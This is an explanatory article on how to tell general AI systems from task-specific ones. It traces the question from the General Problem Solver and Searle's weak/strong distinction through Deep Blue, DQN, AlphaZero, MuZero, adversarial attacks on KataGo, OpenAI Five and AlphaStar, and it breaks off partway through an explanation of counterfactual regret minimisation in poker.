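# General and task-specific AI systems: how to tell them apart and how to measure generality

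## What "general" and "task-specific" mean, and what the words apply to

A task-specific (or narrow) AI system performs well on one task or a small family of tasks, and people have to rebuild or retrain it before it can do anything else. Chess engines and route planners are the usual examples. A general system performs many different tasks. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, also requires a general-purpose system to cope with tasks that its designers did not foresee. On either definition, generality comes in degrees. A program that plays three board games is more general than one that plays a single game, but far less general than a person.

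People use the word "general" to describe the procedure that trained a system, the trained model, the finished product with its surrounding software or, in effect, the people who built it. Much of the argument over whether some AI result was "really" general comes from these different uses.

### Basic terms

A *task* is a standard for judging outcomes. Bieger and colleagues pair it with an *environment*, meaning the objects a system can act on and the rules that govern them. In chess, the board, pieces and rules of movement make up the environment, and the task is to give checkmate. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which developers use to compare systems.

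Most current AI systems contain a *model*, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called *weights*. Training sets the weights. In *reinforcement learning*, the model acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour actions that scored well. In *self-play*, the model plays against itself or an earlier copy, so nobody has to supply expert games. *Search* is a way of using a program, not of training it. The program looks ahead from the current position, tries out moves and replies, and compares the positions they lead to. Developers first train a *large language model* to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and then usually train it further to follow instructions and work through problems.

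*Test-time computation* is the calculation a system does on a particular problem after its ordinary training has ended. Examples include chess search and the long written reasoning that current language models produce before they answer. A *harness* is the software around a model: prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Google's August 2025 announcement *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* uses the word for the layer that connects a model to a game and enforces the rules.

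### The General Problem Solver

The contrast between general and specific programs goes back to the first decade of AI research. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), who wrote programs as theories of human thinking, assumed that a program covers one class of situations and that somebody must modify it when the situation changes. Their Logic Theorist fitted that description, proving theorems in symbolic logic with heuristics (rules of thumb) closely tied to logic.

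A year later they presented the General Problem Solver (GPS) in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Computers and Automation, 1959). GPS works on any problem that can be stated in terms of objects and operators that turn one object into another. Objects and operators could be positions and legal moves in chess, or theorems and rules of inference in mathematics. GPS compares the current object with the goal object, finds the most important difference, and looks up an operator that reduces differences of that type. If the operator can't be applied to the current object, GPS sets a new goal of changing the object so that it can, and repeats the procedure. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this "means-ends analysis" with a parent who has to get a child to nursery school. The difference to reduce is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the car needs a new battery, which a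 repair shop has, and the parent can reach the shop by telephone.

The paper calls GPS general because its heuristics were separate from the subject matter and the same heuristics served for different subjects. But someone had to specify each subject. For symbolic logic, that meant supplying a definition of the objects, twelve operators, six types of difference, a table connecting operators to differences, and a ranking of the differences by importance. The paper works through logic and simple trigonometric identities. It includes chess only to show that the format fits, and notes that no chess or checkers program so far had made essential use of breaking goals into easier ones. The method was general, but the people using GPS contributed a fair amount of the intelligence every time they moved it to a new field.

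### Four things that can be general

A *learning method* is general if the same procedure gives good results on many tasks, even though each model it trains may do only one. A *trained model* is general if a single set of weights performs many tasks. The *deployed system* is the model together with its tools and harness, and it is what people use and what benchmarks usually score. It can do things that the model alone cannot, but a harness written for one game can also make it narrower than the model. *Developers* can also be general, since they can build a chess program one year and a poker program the next without either program gaining anything from the other.

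Changing the task and seeing what someone has to replace helps show which of these is general in a given case.

A chess engine can win a game of chess, and so can a language model. An engine searches through candidate moves and their continuations, uses an evaluator to score each resulting position, and picks the line that scores best (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*). Engines differ mainly in how they search and how they produce the scores. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that was the first to defeat a world champion, scored positions with a complicated evaluation function that people had written by hand. AlphaZero, from Google's AI lab DeepMind, used a neural network that had learned by playing against itself.

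Deep Blue's evaluation function, which depends on chess pieces, is useless for Go, so IBM's engineers would have had to write another. The broad ability in that case lay with the engineers and with the idea of search, which is general. AlphaZero's learning procedure is general because it carries over to Go, but the players it produces are narrow. The weights that play chess do not carry over, so someone has to train a new player.

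The language model can switch tasks without any change to its weights. The user types a different request, and the same model attempts Go or a tax question. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* describes a platform where such models now compete at chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of social deduction. The trained model itself spans these tasks, whether or not it does any of them well.

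That holds only if the model chose the moves, which depends on the harness. Saplin, who runs a chess test for language models, describes a set-up in which the model can receive the board state and a list of legal moves. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* reports that the models had no tools or move validation in the text-only matches that Kaggle, Google's data-science platform, ran in 2025. The difference is large for a weak player. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) mentions an early chess model based on GPT-2 that failed to complete a single game against the weakest setting of the engine Stockfish because it kept making illegal moves. A list of legal moves removes much of that problem, and some of the credit for any win then belongs to whoever wrote the harness. In the extreme case, a harness could send each position to Stockfish and ask the language model to copy out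 the reply. The system would then play superb chess with almost no contribution from the model.

A system can also be task-specific even if it contains a language model. Bhaskar and colleagues built QUEEN, which plays chess and explains its moves in English. They connected a small general-purpose language model to an existing neural network for chess and trained the connection on questions about chess positions. After a first round of training on examples written by a larger language model, they trained QUEEN for seven more rounds on its own analyses, which they checked with the chess engine Stockfish. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697 on the chess site Lichess, where the median Grandmaster is rated 2730. The general models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 2201 and 2071. A lead of about 600 points means winning about 97 games in 100, though each model played only 32 games,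 so the exact figures are uncertain. When the researchers removed the chess network from an early version of QUEEN, its rating fell from 1782 to 514.

QUEEN writes fluent prose, but its strength at chess depends on parts and training that its developers chose for chess. They do claim that the architecture and training procedure are general, and propose using them for robotics and computer use wherever a suitable expert network exists. They tested this method only on chess, so its generality has not yet been shown.

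Suppose a newspaper reports only that an AI has beaten a Grandmaster. If the win came from a general learning method, there is reason to expect that the method can produce strong players of other games, provided that those games have clear rules and are easy to practice, and that somebody pays for the training. If it came from a general model, the same weights may well do better on other problems that require looking ahead, though one game is weak evidence for that. If it came from the harness, it may disappear with a different harness. If the developers deserve most of the credit, the result shows that skilled people with enough time can solve a well-specified problem, but it is little evidence of how the program would do on a different one.

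### What generality is not

Generality is easy to confuse with *level of performance*. The language models of 2025 were already general, and their chess was terrible. In *ChessArena*, a test of 13 models over more than 800 games, none of them beat a program that plays like a human amateur, and some lost to an opponent that moved at random. The Spectator's *LLM chess*, on the Kaggle exhibition tournament of August 2025, found the quality of play "woeful". Google itself conceded that month that specialised engines would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". The ratings that Bhaskar and colleagues measured in 2026 are those of strong players, if still well short of a Grandmaster. So the level rose a great deal in about a year, while the models had been broad all along. (How much chess their developers put into the training is another question, and the ratings cannot settle it.)

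*Autonomy*, the capacity to act without a person directing each step, is also separate from generality. A self-driving car makes its own decisions in traffic for an hour at a time, but IBM's introduction to the subject notes that the models behind such cars are intelligent only within their own domain. A chatbot that only answers questions has very little autonomy, yet it may cover most of the school curriculum.

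*Likeness to humans* is also different from generality, even though people are the standard example of general intelligence. Bhaskar and colleagues mention two chess programs, Maia and Allie, whose makers trained them to predict the move a human player of a given strength would make, rather than the best move. They are among the most humanlike chess programs, but they are still narrow.

### Narrow AI and "weak AI"

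Many writers use "weak AI" as a synonym for narrow AI. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026), for instance, uses it for intelligence narrower than human intelligence and gives chess computers as an example. The philosopher John Searle, whose distinction between "weak" and "strong" AI made the phrase famous, used it in a different sense.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) distinguished weak AI from strong AI. Weak AI is the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind because they let researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind that understands, and that its program explains how people understand. Searle did not object to weak AI. He argued against strong AI by imagining himself in a room, following English rules for matching Chinese symbols until his written answers were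 as good as a native speaker's, even though he still understood no Chinese.

This distinction does not depend on breadth. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories, such as one about a man who storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger. The program relied on a stored representation of the sort of knowledge people have about restaurants. It was very narrow, yet Searle took its supporters to be making the *strong* claim about it. Conversely, if someone built a machine that could do every job a person can do, a follower of Searle could still hold that it understands nothing.

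Writers have confused the two distinctions for years. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) credits Searle with dividing AI into general-purpose and narrow programs, though the accompanying quotation from him is about minds. Even *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026), a critique of loose talk about AI, gives "weak AI" as another name for narrow AI and includes consciousness and emotions in its description of general AI.

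### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

This confusion was one reason for a new term. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on powerful, broadly capable AI and asked friends for a title. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly the same idea. Goertzel disliked that term because it implied that narrow systems were weak, though Deep Blue was strong at chess, and because he knew Searle had already used it in a different sense. "General" also brought to mind the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists take IQ tests to measure. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, although IBM gives 2007.

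He learned afterwards that Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland had used the term first. *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997) discusses future arms races. In it, Gubrud applied the term to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human mind. This sets a standard for deployed systems, which is very different from calling a method general, as Newell, Shaw and Simon did in 1959.

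Researchers have not agreed on a single definition since. In his later survey, *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel lists several related meanings and concedes that none is broadly accepted as the precise one. He also has doubts about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

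## One learning method, separately trained players: chess, Go and Atari

Games are a good test of whether a learning method is general, because the developers of the best-known programs documented in some detail what they built in by hand. Deep Blue's developers built in nearly everything. By 2019, DeepMind's MuZero needed no games played by humans and hardly any of the rules. But each trained player in this line of programs still played only one game.

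### Deep Blue

In *Deep Blue* (2001), Campbell, Hoane and Hsu describe the chess machine they built at IBM. It had 480 purpose-built chips, each of which generated moves with an 8-by-8 grid of circuits, one for each square of the board. The chips also contained the evaluation function, which detected and weighted features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces.

Deep Blue lost its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996. Its team thought the search was already good enough, and spent most of the time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They redesigned it and raised the number of features from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, adding some because of particular problems that had shown up against Kasparov and in practice games against the Grandmaster Joel Benjamin. They also used a database of Grandmaster games. Deep Blue won the 1997 rematch by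 3.5 to 2.5. It examined 126 million positions a second on average in its longer searches.

This approach was of little use for Go. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no scientist had found heuristics that worked for the game.

### DQN: 49 games, 49 networks

DeepMind took the opposite approach with games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. In 2015 Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described a *deep Q-network*, or DQN, in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*. Its input is a stack of four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. For every action available in the game, it outputs a number, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total score the player will collect from situation $s$ by taking action $a$ and then playing as well as possible, with later points counting for less. The program takes the action with the highest number, apart from an occasional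 random one.

Suppose the program takes action $a$, scores $r$ points and lands in a new situation $s'$. It can now make a better estimate of $Q(s,a)$:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

This target is the score it actually received plus its own estimate for the rest of the game, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later points. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the old estimate and the target. Without further changes, training tends to be unstable, partly because consecutive screens are so alike and partly because every update also changes the target. So the researchers stored past experience and trained on random samples of it, and computed the targets with an older copy of the weights that they refreshed only occasionally.

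The researchers gave DQN the screen, the score and the number of actions in each game, but did not tell it what the actions did. They used the same architecture, learning procedure and settings for all 49 games. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a professional games tester scores 100%, DQN scored above 75% on 29 games. In Breakout it learned to dig a tunnel around the side of the wall and send the ball behind it. It did badly at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires planning much further ahead.

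The DQN researchers trained a separate network on each game, so they ended up with 49 narrow players. The training procedure is general across these games, and using the same settings for every game is an important part of the evidence for that. If the researchers had adjusted the settings for each game, they would have contributed some of the skill themselves, much as the users of GPS did.

Still, 49 games on one console are fairly similar. They share a screen format and a joystick, and DQN's convolutional network suits images because it looks for the same local patterns all over them. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, examined how much such built-in assumptions contributed. They built some of them into much simpler linear learners and arrived at one generic set of features for Atari games. If people can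 write down features that work for the whole collection, some of DQN's breadth probably came from its designers' choice of network.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started by learning from a database of human games. Its networks also received hand-designed Go features, such as how many stones a move would capture. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by self-play and used only the stones on the board as input. But it was still tailored to Go in some respects. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't affect play, so the developers turned every training position into eight. They also tuned the search settings automatically.

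Silver, Hubert and colleagues took these things out to make AlphaZero (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). They had to drop the symmetries because chess and shogi (Japanese chess) don't have them. Pawns, for example, move only forward.

AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

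Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for each move, and $v$ estimates the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

The program improves on them with *Monte Carlo tree search*. From the current position it runs a large number of imaginary lines of play, 800 per move during training. At each position along a line it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

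$$Q(s,a) + C\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has tried the move so far, $Q(s,a)$ is the average result of those tries on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move. $\sum_b N(s,b)$ adds up the tries of all the moves in that position. $C$ rises very slowly with that total:

$$C = 1.25 + \log\frac{\sum_b N(s,b) + 19653}{19652}$$

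*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) gives the formula in this form, with constants taken from AlphaZero. $Q$ is higher for moves that have led to good results so far. The rest of the formula adds a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried.

Suppose the search has tried moves in some position 100 times. It tried move A 79 times, with an average result of 0.55, and the network gave A a probability of 0.5. It tried move B only 4 times, with an average result of 0.40, and the network gave B a probability of 0.2. The formula gives scores of about 0.63 for A and 0.90 for B, so the search tries B next even though B's results have been worse. If B's average stays at 0.40, its bonus shrinks with each try, and after seven more tries A has the higher score again.

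A line stops when it reaches a position that is new to the search. The program adds the position to its tree, runs the network on it, and uses $v$ to update the averages of all the moves that led there. If the game is over, the program uses the actual result instead of $v$. When all the lines are done, the program turns the number of tries for each move into a new list of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.

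In self-play, AlphaZero picks moves for both sides in this way, with a probability in proportion to the number of tries, until the game ends with a result $z$ of +1, 0 or −1. Every position from that game now comes with a result and a list of search probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The term $(z-v)^2$ is the squared error in the predicted result. The term $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ is smallest when the network's move probabilities match those of the search, and $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ keeps the weights from growing too large. The next games use the updated weights. The loop works because the search looks ahead, so it usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. The network learns to suggest those moves without searching, and the next search starts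 from these improved suggestions.

### What carried over between the games

Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm, type of network and settings for chess, shogi and Go, with one exception. They scaled the random noise that makes the program explore according to the typical number of legal moves in each game. They also had to represent positions differently for each game. A Go position took 17 grids of numbers, a chess position 119 and a shogi position 362. Chess takes more grids than Go because it needs one for each type of piece and others for details such as castling rights and repetitions. The program also had the complete rules, which it used during search.

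DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, each starting from random weights, so nothing the chess player learned carried over to the shogi player. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go, on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised processors. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost no games to the chess engine Stockfish, won 90 against the shogi program Elmo, and won 60 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. In chess, it searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

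The Go result is the most interesting for generality because AlphaZero did not use the tricks that exploit Go's symmetry but was still slightly stronger than the program that did. *Learning to Play* calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be both general and strong. This is true of the learning method, but each of the three players was trained for only one game.

### MuZero and the rules

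AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the position after a move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. In MuZero, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three uses of the rules with a learned model. One part of the network converts the board or screen into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts move probabilities and a value from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position. Training compares these predictions with the actual rewards, the search probabilities and the later results, but doesn't require the hidden state to resemble a board.

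Schrittwieser and colleagues write that MuZero plays "without any knowledge of the game rules". This is true of its look-ahead, but some knowledge of the rules came in elsewhere. MuZero receives the list of legal moves for the actual position on the board, and a simulator enforces the rules and reports the winner. In chess, the researchers also gave it the last 100 positions, instead of AlphaZero's eight, so that it could predict draws correctly. That choice probably depended on their own knowledge of the rules.

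MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The researchers trained a separate MuZero player for each of 57 Atari games. Its median score was about 20 times that of the human testers, and it beat R2D2, the previous best program, on 42 of the games. One method now covered both board games and video games, which different kinds of program had handled until then. The researchers used different settings for the two groups, though, such as searching 800 lines of play per move in board games and 50 in Atari. They also note that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker.

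MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for each Atari game, which is over ten years of play at the console's 60 frames a second.

| System | Rules | Input features and evaluation terms | Human games | Reward | Settings | What the system learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue (1997) | Built into the chips | Over 8,000 chess features | Grandmaster database | None | Tuned for chess | Very little |
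| DQN (2015) | None | Screen images and number of actions | None | Game score | Same for 49 games | Value of each action |
| AlphaGo (2016) | Full rules | Go board, its symmetries and hand-designed Go features | Database of games | Win or loss | Made for Go | Choice of moves, value of positions |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Full rules | Go board and its symmetries | None | Win or loss | Tuned for Go | Choice of moves, value of positions |
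| AlphaZero (2017) | Full rules | Board grids for each game | None | Win, draw or loss | Same for three games, except noise | Choice of moves, value of positions |
| MuZero (2019) | Legal moves in the current position | Board grids or screen images | None | Result or game score | One group for board games, one for Atari | Choice of moves, value of positions, effects of actions |

The table leaves out one human contribution to every case, the choice of a task with a clear score. From DQN onward, people also needed a simulator in which a program could fail millions of times with little consequence.

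### Programs that read the rules and play

*General game playing* is a branch of research on programs that can play a game from its rules, without practising it first. Michael Genesereth of Stanford University designed a logic language for writing these rules, the Game Description Language. A description gives the starting state, the legal moves, the effect of each move and the conditions for winning. In a competition, the organisers send the programs a description of a game that the programs' developers have not seen, and the programs have to play it. Zillions of Games, a commercial product from 1998, similarly worked from a file of rules.

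The developers of such a program can't give it 8,000 features for a game they have never heard of, and the program doesn't have time to play 44 million games against itself, as AlphaZero did when training for chess. They can give it a general way of searching, and perhaps a way of working out from the rules which positions look promising. As with GPS, somebody has to put every new task into the right format, but the rules of a game provide much less help than the table of differences and operators that GPS needed.

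Unlike a finished AlphaZero player, a general game playing program can move from one game to another with no new training. It meets Bieger and colleagues' requirement that a general system cope with tasks its designers did not foresee, as long as those tasks are games that its rule language can describe, usually ones with a finite number of possible moves. It may not play any of them well, however. It also could not play Atari games unless someone wrote out the rules, while MuZero could learn from the screen. Each approach is broader than the other in one respect, so ranking them by generality would require deciding whether written rules or practice is the smaller requirement.

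### How KataGo loses to weak players

Even within one game, a program's skill can be less general than its rating suggests. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play like AlphaZero, with some Go-specific inputs and improvements to the training.

The researchers trained a second program, the *adversary*, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and learned only from its own moves. The researchers let it run KataGo's network on any position, so its search could predict KataGo's replies, but gave it no access to the weights. As the adversary improved, they trained it against later versions of KataGo and then let KataGo search more.

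Their first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules in use. This was arguably a technicality, so the researchers forbade KataGo to pass in such positions and trained a new adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 *visits* per move (a measure of how many positions it searches), which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

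The adversary was weak enough at Go to lose to human amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. For most of a typical game that KataGo lost to it, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 99%, and this estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture.

People could use the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won, without help from a computer, more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would practically never lose. The attack also works on other programs. The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo with no training against either, and human players have beaten both.

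KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. This soon made KataGo almost immune to the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slightly different ring to win 47% of its games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences at greater length:

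- **More training on ring positions.** The KataGo of May 2024, with over twice as much of this training, still lost 56% of its games to a new adversary at 65,536 visits.
- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, the final KataGo beat the earlier adversaries, but the last one won 42% of the time at 65,536 visits. A separately trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096.
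- **A different type of network.** The researchers replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, the design behind many current image models, and trained it from scratch. It lost 78% of its games to an adapted adversary.

Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. A program trained only against itself may learn a way of judging whether a group of stones is safe that works in its own games but fails on rings. They did not test a strong Go program trained another way, so this remains a hypothesis.

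Despite these defeats, KataGo plays well in the positions that come up in ordinary play, including play against professionals. Players had used it since 2019 without anyone exploiting these weaknesses, as far as Wang and colleagues know. Its failures after extra training are more revealing than the original defeat. A novice can defend against the trick once it has been explained, and variations in the ring make little difference to a human player. KataGo learned to handle the many rings it saw in training, but could not reliably handle rings of another size or with different stones inside.

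Tseng and colleagues found that defending a Go program against any one fixed attack took little computing, and they think training on a large enough collection of attacks might still protect it fully. Building that collection is difficult because, in their repeated rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

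## Systems engineered for one game: Dota 2, StarCraft II, poker and Diplomacy

Unlike chess and Go, where both players see the whole board, Dota 2, StarCraft II, poker and Diplomacy hide information such as an opponent's cards, armies or plans. The two video games also run in real time. The teams that took on these games between 2017 and 2022 differed in how much they built in by hand. The poker programs contain fairly little that is specific to poker, while Cicero, which plays Diplomacy, is a chain of components its developers designed for that game.

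### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one *hero* with its own abilities, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In April 2019 OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains which parts of the system were learned and which were written by hand.

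At each step, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values from the game's software, such as the position and health of every visible unit, rather than an image of the screen. The researchers tried to include only information available to a human player, but a human has to click around the map and menus to find it, while the program received it all at once. They used this data because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame during training would have multiplied the computing required.

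Hand-written scripts controlled the order in which OpenAI Five's heroes bought items and improved their abilities, which items they kept ready for use, and the courier that delivers purchases. Teams take turns choosing heroes before a game, and a conventional search program made OpenAI Five's choices using the network's predicted chance of winning with each of 4.9 million possible line-ups. That number was manageable because the system could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. The researchers also removed items that let a player control several units at once.

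The network made the other decisions, and it learned them through self-play with an existing reinforcement learning algorithm called *proximal policy optimization*, or PPO. A game takes about 20,000 steps, so the final result is a poor guide to which steps were good. The researchers therefore gave points for things that people who know the game consider useful. Destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned every hero on the team 6 points, compared with 5 for winning the game, and a hero that died lost 1 point. They also controlled how far heroes shared their points:

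$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned, $\bar{\rho}$ is the team's average, and $r_i$ is the reward hero $i$ received in training. The researchers raised $\tau$ from 0.3 to 1 during training, so heroes learned first to fight well individually and later to help the team.

Berner and colleagues tested how much the hand-made extra points mattered by training a smaller version only on wins and losses. It still learned to beat their hand-written bot consistently, though it needed much more practice than a version with the extra points. It reached 155 on a rating scale where random play is 0, the bot is about 105, and the version that beat OG is 254. A lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The test used far less computing than the full run, so it is unknown whether the learning method could have reached world-champion level without the extra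 points.

OpenAI also tested the effect of limiting the pool of heroes in Dota 2. Training with 80 heroes slowed the early stages by only about 20%, which suggests that the method could have worked with a larger pool. But OpenAI did not train a strong player with that many heroes.

The main training run lasted ten months and used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second for a day.) The researchers changed the network, its inputs or the version of the game more than twenty times during the run, and developed a method they called "surgery" to carry the trained weights over each change. Afterwards they trained a new player from scratch with the final set-up. This took two months and about 20% of the computing, and the new player won over 98% of its games against the original. Much of the time and computing in the first run therefore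 went into working out the set-up, and a team moving to a different game would probably need to spend a similar amount again.

After the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play the system for four days. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, counting as wins the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, in a total of 42 games. The researchers wanted to test whether creative players could exploit the system consistently, and few did. But people played the Go program KataGo for years before anyone exploited its weakness with rings of stones, so four days without a common winning trick is weak evidence that none exists.

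PPO is the most reusable part of OpenAI Five, and OpenAI later used it to train language models on human ratings. The company also used Rapid, which distributed training across thousands of machines, in its work on robotic manipulation. Berner and colleagues think their approach would work for any contest between two sides that can run as hundreds of thousands of parallel simulations, though they tested it only on Dota 2. OpenAI Five's weights, scripts and rewards can't be used for any other game.

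### AlphaStar

In StarCraft II, players collect resources, build an army and try to destroy their opponent's buildings. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and call for different strategies. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes DeepMind's AlphaStar. AlphaStar relied less on hand-written rules than OpenAI Five did, but much more on games played by humans.

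The researchers first trained AlphaStar to imitate people because self-play alone would be unlikely to discover many good strategies. For example, if a program that fights well with ground troops tries aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose, so training will push it back to ground troops. AlphaStar learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and imitation alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players.

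AlphaStar then improved by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning, but human games still guided it. The researchers sampled strategies from those games, such as the order in which to construct buildings, and sometimes gave AlphaStar extra reward for following one. They also penalised it for moving too far from the choices the imitating network would make.

AlphaStar's strength came largely from both human games and the training that followed. In a simplified test with one map and one race, the full method reached a rating of 1,540, while imitation alone reached 936. Without human data, the same method reached 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" computer opponent.

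Ordinary self-play has another problem in StarCraft II, where strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. A program can chase its own tail around such a cycle without getting any better. DeepMind's answer was a *league* of programs that trained at the same time. The *main agents* played against themselves and all earlier players in the league, with more games against the opponents that gave them trouble. In about half of a main agent's games, the chance of meeting a particular earlier player was proportional to

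$$(1-x)^p$$

where $x$ is the agent's win rate against that player and $p$ is a positive number. With $p=2$, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one that it beats 90% of the time. Other programs, called *exploiters*, looked for weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole. They had much the same job as the adversary that beat KataGo, except that the main agents could learn from their losses while training was still going on.

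The league trained twelve programs for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised processors. Each race had its own main agent, so even within one game DeepMind produced three specialists. They played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, and all three reached Grandmaster level, above 99.8% of ranked players.

AlphaStar played the full game under limits the researchers worked out with professional players. It had to move a camera to see parts of the map in detail, and could take at most 22 different actions in five seconds. Its final rating came from 30 games for each race, on four maps. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that, because opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, the test did not measure how well it would perform against people who studied it and played it repeatedly.

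Imitation, reinforcement learning and the league could all be used in other competitive games, but imitation requires a large archive of human play. DeepMind (2019) said it expected the methods to apply to many other domains, but Vinyals and colleagues tested them only on StarCraft II. AlphaStar's network also used components that researchers had developed for other purposes, including the attention mechanism found in language models.

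### Counterfactual regret minimisation

A poker player has to bluff sometimes, but not so often that opponents can count on it. The value of an action therefore depends on how often the player takes it, which is a problem for the kind of search used in chess and Go. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*. Suppose a program looks one move ahead and assumes its opponent will choose each option a third of the time. Rock, paper and scissors then all have the same value, so the program may play rock every time, and its opponent can always win by switching to paper.

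The program needs a mixture of actions instead of a single best one. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a *Nash equilibrium* provides a safe mixture, because it is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy will not lose on average, as long as the rules favour neither side.

*Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR) is a way of approaching an equilibrium through self-play. After each practice hand, the program works out what every available action would have earned, including the ones it did not take. It then updates the *regret* for each action $a$:

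$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + v_t(a) - \sum_b \sigma_t(b)\,v_t(b)$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in hand $t$, and $\sigma_t(b)$ is the probability that the program chose action $b$ in that hand. The sum is therefore what its mix of actions earned on average. In the next hand, the program chooses only among actions with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret.

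Suppose the program and its opponent have each put one chip in the pot, and the opponent then bets two more. The program can fold and lose one chip, or call and either win or lose three. Its hand beats only a bluff. It starts by calling half the time.

| Hand | Opponent's bet | Chance of calling | Result of folding | Result of calling | Average for the mixture | Total regret for folding | Total regret for calling |
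|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bluff | 50% | −1 | +3 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
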